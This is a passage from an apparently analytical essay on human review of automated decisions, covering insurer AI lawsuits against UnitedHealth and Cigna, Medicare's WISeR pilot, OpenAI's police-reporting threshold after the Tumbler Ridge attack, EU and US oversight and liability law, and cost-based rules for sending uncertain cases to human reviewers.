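In a March 2026 *Order*, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to produce records going back to 2017, two years before it says it began using nH Predict. The plaintiffs can then compare its practices before and after it adopted the tool. The company must also disclose how the tool works, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and what its internal AI review board discussed. It doesn't have to hand over the tool's source code, data or rules, which will make it harder for outsiders to test how accurate the predictions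 are.

If the plaintiffs win, some of the compensation may go to members who never had a claim refused. One of their theories, explained in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), is that all members overpaid for their plans because they paid for human review they didn't get. They also propose damages for the breach itself. In September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can block damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator.

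*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for asking the court to treat the case as a class action, and of December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. At the September hearing, the court asked both sides to propose later dates, so a trial may come later. By December 2027, more than eight years will have passed since UnitedHealth began using the tool.

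### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's PxDx system compares the diagnosis on a claim with the test or procedure the doctor billed for. If the two don't match Cigna's list, the claim goes to a company doctor to refuse. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours, compared with 50,000 hours if each check took ten minutes.

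The 1.2 seconds is an average, and doctors who sign refusals in batches don't open the files one by one. In the search model, if finding an error takes six minutes on average, a 1.2-second check would catch about one in 300. If the report is accurate, the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to the software's decisions.

Cigna has said that PxDx checks the coding of common, low-cost procedures so that it can pay doctors faster, and that the review never denies care, because it happens after treatment. But a patient can still receive the bill when the insurer refuses to pay. Simple code-matching could be very accurate, in which case short checks would matter less, but there is no public figure for the share of the 300,000 refusals that were wrong.

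Patients have sued Cigna in California. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, says their central allegation is batch refusals at a rate of about one a second. Under the court's April *Minute Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 15 October to ask for class-action status and Cigna has until 23 December to oppose it. The plaintiffs' reply isn't due until February 2027, so the court is unlikely to decide before then whether the patients can sue as a group.

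### Medicare's WISeR pilot

WISeR, the Medicare pilot that began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, is too new to have a confirmed error count. Medicare says "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine every recommendation not to pay (quoted in Mondaq, 2026), a safeguard that plaintiffs say UnitedHealth and Cigna lacked.

But those clinicians work for a company that is paid a share of the savings from refusals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, puts the share at up to 20%, so the company could earn up to $1,000 by refusing a $5,000 treatment. If doctors got 70% of its wrongful refusals reversed, which cancels the payment, a wrongful refusal would still earn the company $300 on average. A careful ten-minute check by a clinician paid $5 a minute would cost the company $50, plus that $300 if the check found the error.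 The company would gain from checking only if Medicare penalised it for mistakes, through audits or the loss of its contract.

Paying for savings also has a purpose, because a company paid the same for every review would have little reason to look hard for waste.

EFF also alleges that approval rates in Texas are far below the roughly 92% typical of private Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare would expect a lower rate from a pilot aimed at treatments with a history of waste, so the comparison doesn't show that the additional refusals were mistakes.

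EFF asked for records on WISeR's safeguards and performance in late January 2026 and sued in March, saying Medicare had not answered. The lawsuit seeks the records but doesn't try to stop the pilot. In Michigan and Australia, the damaging documents and figures emerged only after the errors had reached tens of thousands of people. The records EFF wants could show much earlier how often clinicians disagree with WISeR's software.

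### The warning that OpenAI didn't pass on

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a school. About 25 other people were injured. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account for breaking its rules but had not told the police.

In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and that staff then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to report it. They banned it but saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was the company's threshold for going to the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, says that about a dozen employees looked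 at the account, that some wanted to contact the police, and that company leaders decided against it. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention a disagreement.

People seem to have reviewed this case, and if Edelson's account is right, they gave it more attention than almost any benefit claim or insurance request gets. The decision depended on how much evidence OpenAI required before reporting a user, so more review time might not have changed it.

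A high threshold for reporting users to police saves the company some work, but it mainly protects users. OpenAI has argued that frequent reports would cause distress when police arrive unannounced at a young person's home. Suppose the company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of their owners would go on to attack someone. Reporting every account would send police to 9,990 people who would never have done so. Requiring a stated target, weapon and date would spare nearly all of them, but it would miss any attacker who didn't give the chatbot those details.

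OpenAI has lowered its threshold for reporting users. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that the company can report a user even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

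The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary promised to improve that system too.

DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The changes in O'Leary's letter apply to future cases and include no compensation for the families. It isn't known whether a report in June 2025 would have led the police to prevent the attack.

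### Where the cases agree, and what is missing

In Michigan and Australia, the operator acted first and left the people affected to prove the mistake afterwards. The insurance plaintiffs describe the same sequence.

| Case | Check before the decision took effect | Who mainly saved or gained | Compensation | Time from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | None in about 20,000 false accusations | State agency | $20 million settlement, January 2024 | 10 years |
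| Robodebt | The accused person had to explain the difference | Australian government | Two settlements, with payments due until July 2028 | 13 years |
| nH Predict | Disputed | UnitedHealth, if the allegations are true | None from the lawsuit so far | At least 8 years to a trial |
| PxDx | 1.2 seconds on average, as reported | Cigna, if the allegations are true | None from the lawsuit so far | At least 4 years to a class ruling |

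Winning an appeal helped the person who won but didn't correct the process. Australian officials kept averaging incomes after repeated losses at the tribunal. Tetzloff's wife won her appeal, but the insurer stopped paying again weeks later. An operator that recorded why it lost each appeal could find a faulty rule from a handful of reversals. If it only pays the winner, it will repeat the mistake for everyone else.

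Taxpayers, including the people falsely accused, paid the MiDAS and Robodebt settlements. The people who designed the systems didn't personally pay. The companies being sued could eventually recover some of their costs through higher premiums. Large settlements can make an organisation more careful, but Michigan's came long after the agency had changed its procedures.

These cases can't show how often automated decisions go wrong, because lawyers, journalists and commissions investigate failures and rarely look at systems that work. Four well-known failures could have come from ten such systems or ten thousand. Many failures also stay hidden. Someone who wrongly loses $80 is unlikely to sue, and a patient who believes a refusal letter has no reason to look for a lawyer.

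These cases also can't show whether people would have done better. Staff made errors before MiDAS, and the findings with human involvement were often wrong too. Robodebt's mistake was a human policy that a computer applied on a large scale. Automation made the damage much larger, but the case is weak evidence about the accuracy of modern AI.

Hindsight affects the Tumbler Ridge case most, because everyone now knows which banned account belonged to an attacker. OpenAI's reviewers saw it among others that may have looked just as alarming, and O'Leary's letter doesn't give the number of similar accounts whose owners harmed nobody. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the old threshold was careless or the new one will mostly send police to harmless people.

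## Laws that require review or assign the cost of errors

The two remaining claims in the nH Predict lawsuit rest on UnitedHealth's promise that clinicians would make the decisions. An operator that has made no such promise is bound only by the law. Some laws require people to check decisions, some make the operator or its supplier pay for mistakes, and some make the operator give reasons and hear appeals.

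A legal duty to review AI decisions doesn't change who loses money when a reviewer misses an error. An operator that gains from skipping review therefore has a reason to do as little as the law allows, so the duty's effect depends partly on whether the law sets any minimum for reviewers' time, authority or competence.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the operator to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

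Neither article sets a minimum time. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, operators can also organise their own resources as they choose when they carry out the supplier's oversight measures. A regulator could argue that 80 seconds per file does not give reviewers the "necessary support", but the duties haven't taken effect, so nobody has had to rule on it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a specific number of reviewers in only one case. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the operator acts on it. In the search model, two independent 80-second checks would catch 36% of errors, compared with 20% for one check, though two people looking at the same suggested match may well make the same mistake. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from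 this requirement, although their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

The AI Act also requires suppliers to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that regulators will find the awareness duty hard to enforce. A warning on the screen might satisfy that duty, but Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output.

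These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| System | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as credit scoring, hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
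| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems used by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change to their design |

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so late standards won't delay them again. But a lender that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it may never have to comply. That rewards operators for buying early and for keeping an old system unchanged when a better one exists.

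The Act's list of uses also doesn't clearly cover an AI company's decision to ban an account, or a private insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment, since the entry for health insurance is about risk assessment and pricing. The Act probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt either, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

Operators of every kind of AI system already have one duty concerning staff competence, but the 2026 regulation weakened it. They previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development.

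### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and covers simple software as well as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated this right as a ban that applies even when nobody invokes it (CJEU, 2023).

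The ban doesn't apply when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't set the reviewer's time, authority or competence. As with appeals, people get a review only if they ask for one.

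SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, referred to as OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

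The Court of Justice rejected that argument. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays such a determining role. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the refusal, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it wouldn't have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

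The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve whatever the machine recommends. But "almost all cases" gives no exact threshold, and Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A court that hears different evidence could reach a different result.

How often reviewers agree with an AI is a poor test of whether they are thinking, as with Claude Code's approval prompts. With 80-second checks, the example agency's reviewers uphold 93% of the AI's recommended denials. If the AI were wrong once in 300 denials, perfect reviewers would uphold 99.7%. Under some of the guidance that Green surveyed, decisions count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. That test would rate careful reviewers of an accurate system below hurried reviewers of an inaccurate one.

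The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) then welcomed a compromise text, prepared for the member states, that appeared to drop the change. The member states announced their position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree on their own position. The existing article and the SCHUFA ruling stand until the two sides reach a deal.

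### American rules on refusing treatment

A federal rule on coverage decisions has applied to Medicare Advantage insurers since January 2024. Mondaq summarizes it as a ban on using AI as the sole basis for a denial. Insurers must consider each patient's circumstances, and a doctor or another professional with suitable expertise must review any denial on medical grounds. In February 2024, CMS issued guidance saying that software may help predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but that the prediction alone can't justify ending it. The families in the nH Predict case accuse UnitedHealth of doing something similar to this, although the insurer stopped paying for Gene Lokken's care in 2022, before the rule applied.

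California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician who is competent in the medical issues can make those decisions. Other states have since passed laws with different wording.

| Rule | Authority | Competence | What the reviewer must do | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | A professional must review medical refusals | Suitable expertise | Consider the individual patient | None |
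| California SB 1120 | Only a clinician can refuse | Competent in the medical issues | Consider the patient's own history | None |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical directors must use independent judgement | Clinical staff | Review each denial individually | None |
| Maryland HB 820 and Nebraska LB 77 | AI can't be the sole basis | Not in the ban itself | Not in the ban itself | None |
| Indiana HB 1271 | A person must be involved | Not in the ban itself | Review the patient's medical record | None |

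A ban on relying "solely" on AI is the easiest rule to satisfy. A Cigna doctor signing refusals at the reported average of 1.2 seconds each could claim to have made every decision. That claim would be much harder to defend under Arizona's requirement of individual review. Indiana's law, passed in March 2026, is more specific, but it covers only downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. If reading a record took one minute, 300,000 decisions would take 5,000 hours, compared with about 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

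None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, but other rules limit how long an answer can take. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had seven days to answer a standard request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one. Deadlines protect patients from long waits, but without a minimum standard of review they also make reviewers more likely to skim.

### Who has to pay

EU member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. De Chiara and colleagues note that it extends strict liability to software and AI, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the producer was negligent. The person must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though a court can presume either if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

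The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so someone who wrongly loses a benefit and has to borrow money gets no compensation under it. It also places most of the liability on the producer. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, supplier liability often leaves the operator with too little reason to check.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped more of the people operators turn down. De Chiara and colleagues write that it would have introduced a presumption of fault for AI operators across a broad range of damage. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, so most claims against operators depend on national law.

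The GDPR lets people claim compensation for breaches, including for distress, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Liability depends on whether the operator broke the rules, not on whether its decision was correct. An operator can owe compensation for correctly refusing someone with no human involvement, but may owe nothing under Article 22 if its reviewer overlooks an obvious mistake. Operators therefore have a stronger reason to show that a person took part than to make sure the person found the errors.

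In many American states, a policyholder can sue an insurer for bad faith, which means unreasonably refusing a valid claim, and win more than the insurer owed. Federal law blocks most such claims by members of private employers' health plans. A member of one of these plans who sues and wins usually recovers the cost of the treatment and sometimes legal fees. If an insurer wrongly refuses a $5,000 treatment and has a 12% chance of having to pay for it, the refusal costs it $600 on average instead of $5,000, so wrongful denials can be profitable even if the insurer is occasionally caught.

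According to Steep (2026), in *Unlimited Liability*, suppliers usually disclaim liability for errors by contract, and businesses accept the risk by using the product. Steep calls the current legal framework "genuinely alarming" for those businesses, partly because they don't fully understand how the systems fail. Liability gives a business a reason to check the AI's decisions, but a business that can't see how accurate the AI is will find it hard to decide how much checking is enough.

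Some operators may also lose their insurance cover for generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An operator without cover has more reason to avoid mistakes, but if it makes many, it may not have the money to compensate people.

Even where somebody is liable, some losses usually stay with the affected person.

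| Loss | Why the person usually bears it |
|---|---|
| Delay | Getting the benefit back doesn't undo a loan, a missed rent payment or months of pain |
| Small sums | A lawyer would cost more than the claim is worth |
| Harm with no provable cause | The operator holds the records, and a patient might have got worse even with treatment |
| Late discovery | The time limit may pass first, as it did for one of the Michigan plaintiffs |

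Class actions make small claims worth bringing, but they take years. A fixed payment for every reversed denial, with no proof of loss required, would be quicker. Robodebt's second settlement includes a similar option. At the example agency, where 12% of wrongly denied people appeal, a $50 payment for each successful appeal would raise the average cost of an escaped error from $12 to $18, the point at which checking starts to save the agency money. If the payment also raised the share who appeal to 20%, the average cost would be $30. The agency would then save money by checking each denial for about three minutes, which would catch 180 of the 450 errors.

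### Reasons, published figures and appeals

Article 86 of the AI Act lets someone affected by a decision ask the operator for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, campaigned for the article and argues that people can't challenge wrong decisions if the algorithm is too obscure for them to see the reasons.

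It isn't clear when people can use the Article 86 right. The 2026 regulation postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems, but not Article 86 itself. Because Article 86 covers only those systems, it may have no practical effect until December 2027. The GDPR already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, which is why the SCHUFA ruling mattered to OQ.

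Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers in the United States have had to give doctors a specific reason each time they refuse prior authorization. The EU's Digital Services Act requires more of online platforms, which must explain why they removed a post or suspended an account and state whether software made the decision. All but the smallest platforms must also give users at least six months to complain free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the answers, which can't come from software alone. Human review therefore happens after an error has probably already done some harm, but reviewers don't have to check the millions of decisions that nobody disputes.

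Published figures can also give operators a reason to prevent errors, if the figures are hard to manipulate. An insurer can lower its overturn rate by making better initial decisions, but also by rejecting more appeals. Its denial rate falls if it approves more patients or if doctors stop sending requests they expect it to deny. Figures from an outside review of a random sample of denials avoid both problems, but the federal rule that made insurers post their percentages doesn't require such a review.

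Delay costs the operator more if it has to keep paying benefits during an appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that welfare agencies must offer a hearing before stopping payments that people depend on. Medicaid recipients who appeal before a cut takes effect can usually keep their benefits until the hearing decision. If an agency wrongly decides to stop a $1,000 monthly benefit and takes three months to hear the appeal, this protection spares the recipient a $3,000 shortfall. It also gives the agency a reason to decide quickly, because it may never recover the money from people who turn out to be ineligible. New applicants don't get this protection because they have no payments to continue.

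### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that staff can override the algorithm, and the strictest require "meaningful" human oversight.

Green argues that people can't do what oversight policies expect of them. In the studies he cites, people often override algorithms when they shouldn't, and explanations can make them trust wrong advice more. None of the policies defines meaningful oversight. They describe it as including the authority to override the system, an understanding of how it works, and a willingness to weigh all the evidence, but Green finds little evidence that these improve decisions.

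Green's larger objection is that oversight rules make faulty systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a tool can't improve sentences unless it can change them, so one that can only confirm what judges would do anyway is useless. He argues that if the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should have kept the scores from judges until the tool improved.

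Oversight rules can also shift the blame to reviewers. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the system's suppliers blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Green considers the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they had chosen to use the system.

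Green would keep human review, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why the algorithm is appropriate and give evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would be able to review and approve this justification before the agency uses the system. He also thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that staff would have to override often.

His objection is weaker against the AI Act than against a rule that relies on review alone, because Article 14 is meant particularly to address risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. The objection applies fully to Article 22 of the GDPR, where adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside the ban without making it more accurate.

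Much of Green's evidence also comes from predictions that a judge can't check when deciding, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas reviewers of benefit claims can look at a payslip. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught mistyped figures far more often than misapplied definitions. Review may therefore be worth requiring for some kinds of error and nearly useless for others. This supports Green's demand for evidence more than his general pessimism. He accepts that better designs could help, such as asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the machine's.

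His alternative has practical problems too. When AI errors are rare, an agency would struggle to gather evidence that its oversight works, unless it planted errors for reviewers to catch. A slow approval process also delays systems that would make fewer mistakes than the staff they assist, which harms applicants. A written justification can also be dishonest. The Robodebt proposal misled Australia's Cabinet, though public review might have exposed this.

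### Evidence that the rules change review

The AI Act's oversight duties haven't started, so their effect can't be measured yet. The Medicare rule has applied for almost three years, but the published figures only count decisions and don't measure how carefully people made them. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 6.4% of requests in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024, the rule's first year. The increase doesn't show that the rule failed, because the requests and the insurers' other policies may also have changed.

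To measure a rule's effect, researchers would need to know how long reviewers spend on each file, which insurers don't publish. They would also need the results of random audits from before and after the rule took effect, or from states with and without such a rule.

The US Patent Office's quotas give better evidence that rules can change review, although they don't involve AI. Examiners searched less and granted more patents as their allotted hours fell. A law could set a minimum number of minutes for checking an AI denial, and an inspector could verify this from computer logs more easily than whether a review was "meaningful". But an operator could comply by having reviewers leave files open on their screens. A regulator could test whether reviewers were reading the files by putting deliberate errors into the operator's queue.

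## Choosing an acceptable error rate

A regulator that plants errors in an operator's review queue can count how many get through, but it still has to decide how many are acceptable. That depends on the losses each kind of mistake causes and on whose losses count.

### When a denial is worth the risk

Suppose an applicant is ineligible with probability q, a wrongful denial costs D and a wrongful approval costs A. Denying the applicant has an expected cost of (1 − q) × D, and approving has an expected cost of q × A. Denial is therefore the cheaper choice only when

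q > D/(D + A)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), a machine learning paper, credits this kind of threshold to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. One minus the threshold, A/(D + A), is the highest acceptable chance that an unreviewed denial is wrong.

At the example agency, each wrongful denial costs $412, of which the agency loses $12. Suppose a wrongful approval costs $100 and the agency pays all of it.

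| Losses counted | D | A | Deny only if the chance of ineligibility is above | Acceptable chance that a denial is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $412 | $100 | 80% | 20% |
| The agency's only | $12 | $100 | 11% | 89% |
| Everyone's, with costlier approvals | $412 | $1,000 | 29% | 71% |

An agency that counts only its own losses would refuse people who are very probably entitled to the money. Its current AI gets one denial in three wrong, which is below the 89% limit that counts only the agency's losses but above the 20% limit that counts everyone's. If nobody could review the 1,350 daily denials and they all looked equally doubtful, denying everyone would cost $185,400 a day, of which the agency would pay $5,400. Approving everyone would cost $90,000 a day, and the agency would pay all of it.

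The estimates needn't be exact. With A at $100, the threshold is 67% if a wrongful denial costs $200 and 89% if it costs $800, and the agency's AI fails or barely passes at every value in that range. But the rule does need accurate probabilities, and *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a score that only ranks people from less to more suspicious isn't enough. Among applicants to whom the AI gives an 80% chance of being ineligible, about 80% should turn out to be ineligible. The agency can test this only by checking a sample of people at every score, including some it would normally approve.

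### Sending uncertain cases to a person

An operator can also pass a case to a reviewer. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when this is worthwhile, and the result is known as the reject option. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) gives the simplest form of the rule, in which the software decides only when its chance of error is lower than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

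Suppose a review costs $20 and always gives the right answer, and let q be the probability that denial is correct. A wrongful approval costs $100, so approving without review has an expected cost below $20 if q is below 20%. A wrongful denial costs $412, so denying without review has an expected cost below $20 only if q is above about 95%. Reviewers should see everyone in between. An agency that counted only the $12 it pays itself for a wrongful denial would never use a $20 review, since it could keep its expected loss to $10.71 or less by choosing whichever decision had the lower expected loss.

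Reviewers make mistakes too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for this by subtracting their remaining error rate, so that review is worthwhile when the chance that the machine is right is below

1 − r − c/L

where r is the chance that a reviewed case is still wrong, c the cost of the review and L the loss from an error. If 5% of the agency's reviewed denials were still wrongful, the upper edge of the band would fall from 95% to 90%. Above that, sending the case to a reviewer would add more cost than it saved.

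When there are too few reviewers for the whole band, they should take the cases where a review is expected to save the most. For the agency, those are the cases of people closest to the 80% threshold. This has the same effect as raising the price of a review until the number of cases worth reviewing matches the number reviewers can handle.

| Effective cost of a review | Approve unread if q is below | Deny unread if q is above |
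|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | 95% |
| $50 | 50% | 88% |
| $70 | 70% | 83% |
| Over $80 | 80% | 80% |

When reviewers are scarce, the range of cases sent to them should narrow at both ends, with more unread approvals as well as more unread denials. An agency that denies all its unread cases gets the approvals wrong. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) approaches the same problem from the other direction. It fixes the share of cases that software must decide, then minimises the errors among them.

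Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested the reject option on predictions of days when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They assumed that a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as a review and a false alarm three times as much. Under these assumptions, an expert should check a "safe" prediction if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "warm" prediction only if that chance is above 33%. On 1,208 test days, Chow's rule sent 31% of days to an expert. Errors and reviews together cost the equivalent of 0.416 reviews a day, compared with 0.596 for the best fully automatic threshold. A more elaborate model was slightly better at ranking the predictions by risk, but it sent 44% of days for review and cost 0.567. These tests assumed reviewer accuracy rather than measuring it. Yu and colleagues also show that review improves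 accuracy only if reviewers do better than the AI on the cases they receive, which in their data meant being right about 93% of the time.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a case's priority for review should depend not only on its risk but also on how much harm the error would do, what the review costs, and whether a reviewer can do anything about it. If an applicant's doctor left out a record, reading the file for another ten minutes won't help, but a phone call might. In the paper's own test, ranking by risk alone did almost as well on one main measure when reviewers could check 20% of outputs, so the other factors may matter little where errors are all about equally easy to fix.

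### The three factors in Mathews v. Eldridge

Courts face a similar choice when they decide how much procedure a government owes someone before ending their benefits. George Eldridge had received American disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 he reported that his condition hadn't improved, but a state agency consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist and decided he was no longer disabled. Instead of appealing, Eldridge sued for a hearing before the payments stopped, a right welfare recipients had won in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

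The Supreme Court ruled against him. Writing for the majority, Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, listed what a court should weigh:

- **The private interest:** what the person stands to lose.
- **The risk of error:** how likely the existing procedure is to take the benefit away wrongly, and how much an additional safeguard would probably help.
- **The public interest:** what the safeguard would cost the government in money and administration.

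Anyone who won an appeal received full back pay, so Powell saw uninterrupted income during the appeal as the only private interest at stake. He thought a disabled worker usually needed that income less than a welfare recipient, because disability benefits don't depend on need and the worker might have savings or other support. A hearing would add little accuracy, since these decisions rested mainly on written medical reports. And if payments continued until the hearing, most people would ask for one, and the government would recover little of what it had paid to those who lost. Powell warned that deserving claimants might end up bearing some of that cost.

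The two sides in the case cited reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%. The highest rate covered only people who had lost a first appeal and gone on to a hearing. Reversals at any stage came to 12.2% of all denials, or 3.3% without those made at the first appeal, which usually took about two months. Powell considered such figures relevant but not decisive, partly because people could add new evidence on appeal.

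The test uses the same three quantities as the cost rule (D, the error rate and the price of a check), but judges must weigh them without a common unit. D is also easy to understate, because back pay doesn't undo all the harm done when payments stop. Lexplug's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a case summary, includes the dissenting justices' point that Eldridge lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession after his payments stopped.

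*K.W. v. Armstrong* is a high-stakes example. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), Idaho used an automated tool to set Medicaid care budgets for people with developmental disabilities. It cut some budgets without explanation, and a court found that this violated due process. The private interest is very strong because the money may pay for help with eating and washing. An explanation costs little and lets a family spot a wrong entry, so it easily passes the test.

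It is harder to decide whether to hold a hearing before the cut, because delay does harm either way. Suppose the tool reduces 300 people's budgets by $1,000 a month, 100 of the cuts are mistaken, and hearings take three months. If the cuts take effect at once, the 100 people go without $300,000 of care. If the cuts wait for the hearings, the state spends $600,000 on the other 200 people that could have served people still waiting for a place. Hearings should come first if wrongly withholding a dollar of care does more than twice as much harm as wrongly spending one, which is plausible when the care is basic. Holding hearings within a month would reduce both sums by two-thirds.

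A harmless coding question that Claude's classifiers pass to a weaker model is a low-stakes example. The Constitution doesn't bind a private company, but the same factors apply. The user loses perhaps ten minutes rephrasing the question. If a person had to check every flagged request first, and the queue took an hour, 1,100 wrongly flagged users would lose 1,100 hours instead of about 183, so the review would hurt the people it was meant to protect. Letting flagged requests through while they wait for review would avoid that delay, but the few harmful ones could then cause damage. Telling users promptly that they were flagged and giving them a quick way to report mistakes works better here, unless the same person is blocked every day or loses an account.

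Delay can also deny people a benefit without any wrong decision. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) discusses *Knodell*, a lawsuit about SNAP food aid in which some applicants faced long telephone waits or couldn't reach staff. The paper calls this "emergent arbitrariness" because the failure comes from the system as a whole rather than from any single rule or calculation. An error rate that counts only completed decisions leaves these people out.

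### Whether matching human accuracy is enough

Naito points out that the number of errors can rise even when the error rate falls. If an agency receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, it makes 50% more harmful approvals. Naito raises this as an objection to operators, who may argue that their AI gives faster answers without putting anyone at greater risk because it makes no more mistakes than the staff it replaces.

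That objection is strongest when each error hurts a third party, as approving an unsafe product can. When errors hurt the applicants themselves, the error rate per eligible person is the better measure, because handling three times as many applications also gives three times as many people an answer.

A more general problem with using the old human error rate as the standard is that it usually depended on how the work happened to be staffed. If the example agency's employees had also got one denial in three wrong, 18.8-minute checks would still have reduced total losses from $185,400 a day to $33,500. The operator should compare its AI with the best procedure it could reasonably afford, not with its past record.

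There is a good argument for using AI even if it is only as accurate as human employees. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that when a court orders an agency to correct one shared system, the correction applies to every case, whereas thousands of individual employees are hard to correct. But a shared system also spreads mistakes across cases, as Robodebt's averaging rule did. Equal accuracy is therefore more acceptable from an operator that looks for faults and fixes them quickly than from one that acts only after losing a lawsuit.

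### Speed for many and losses for a few

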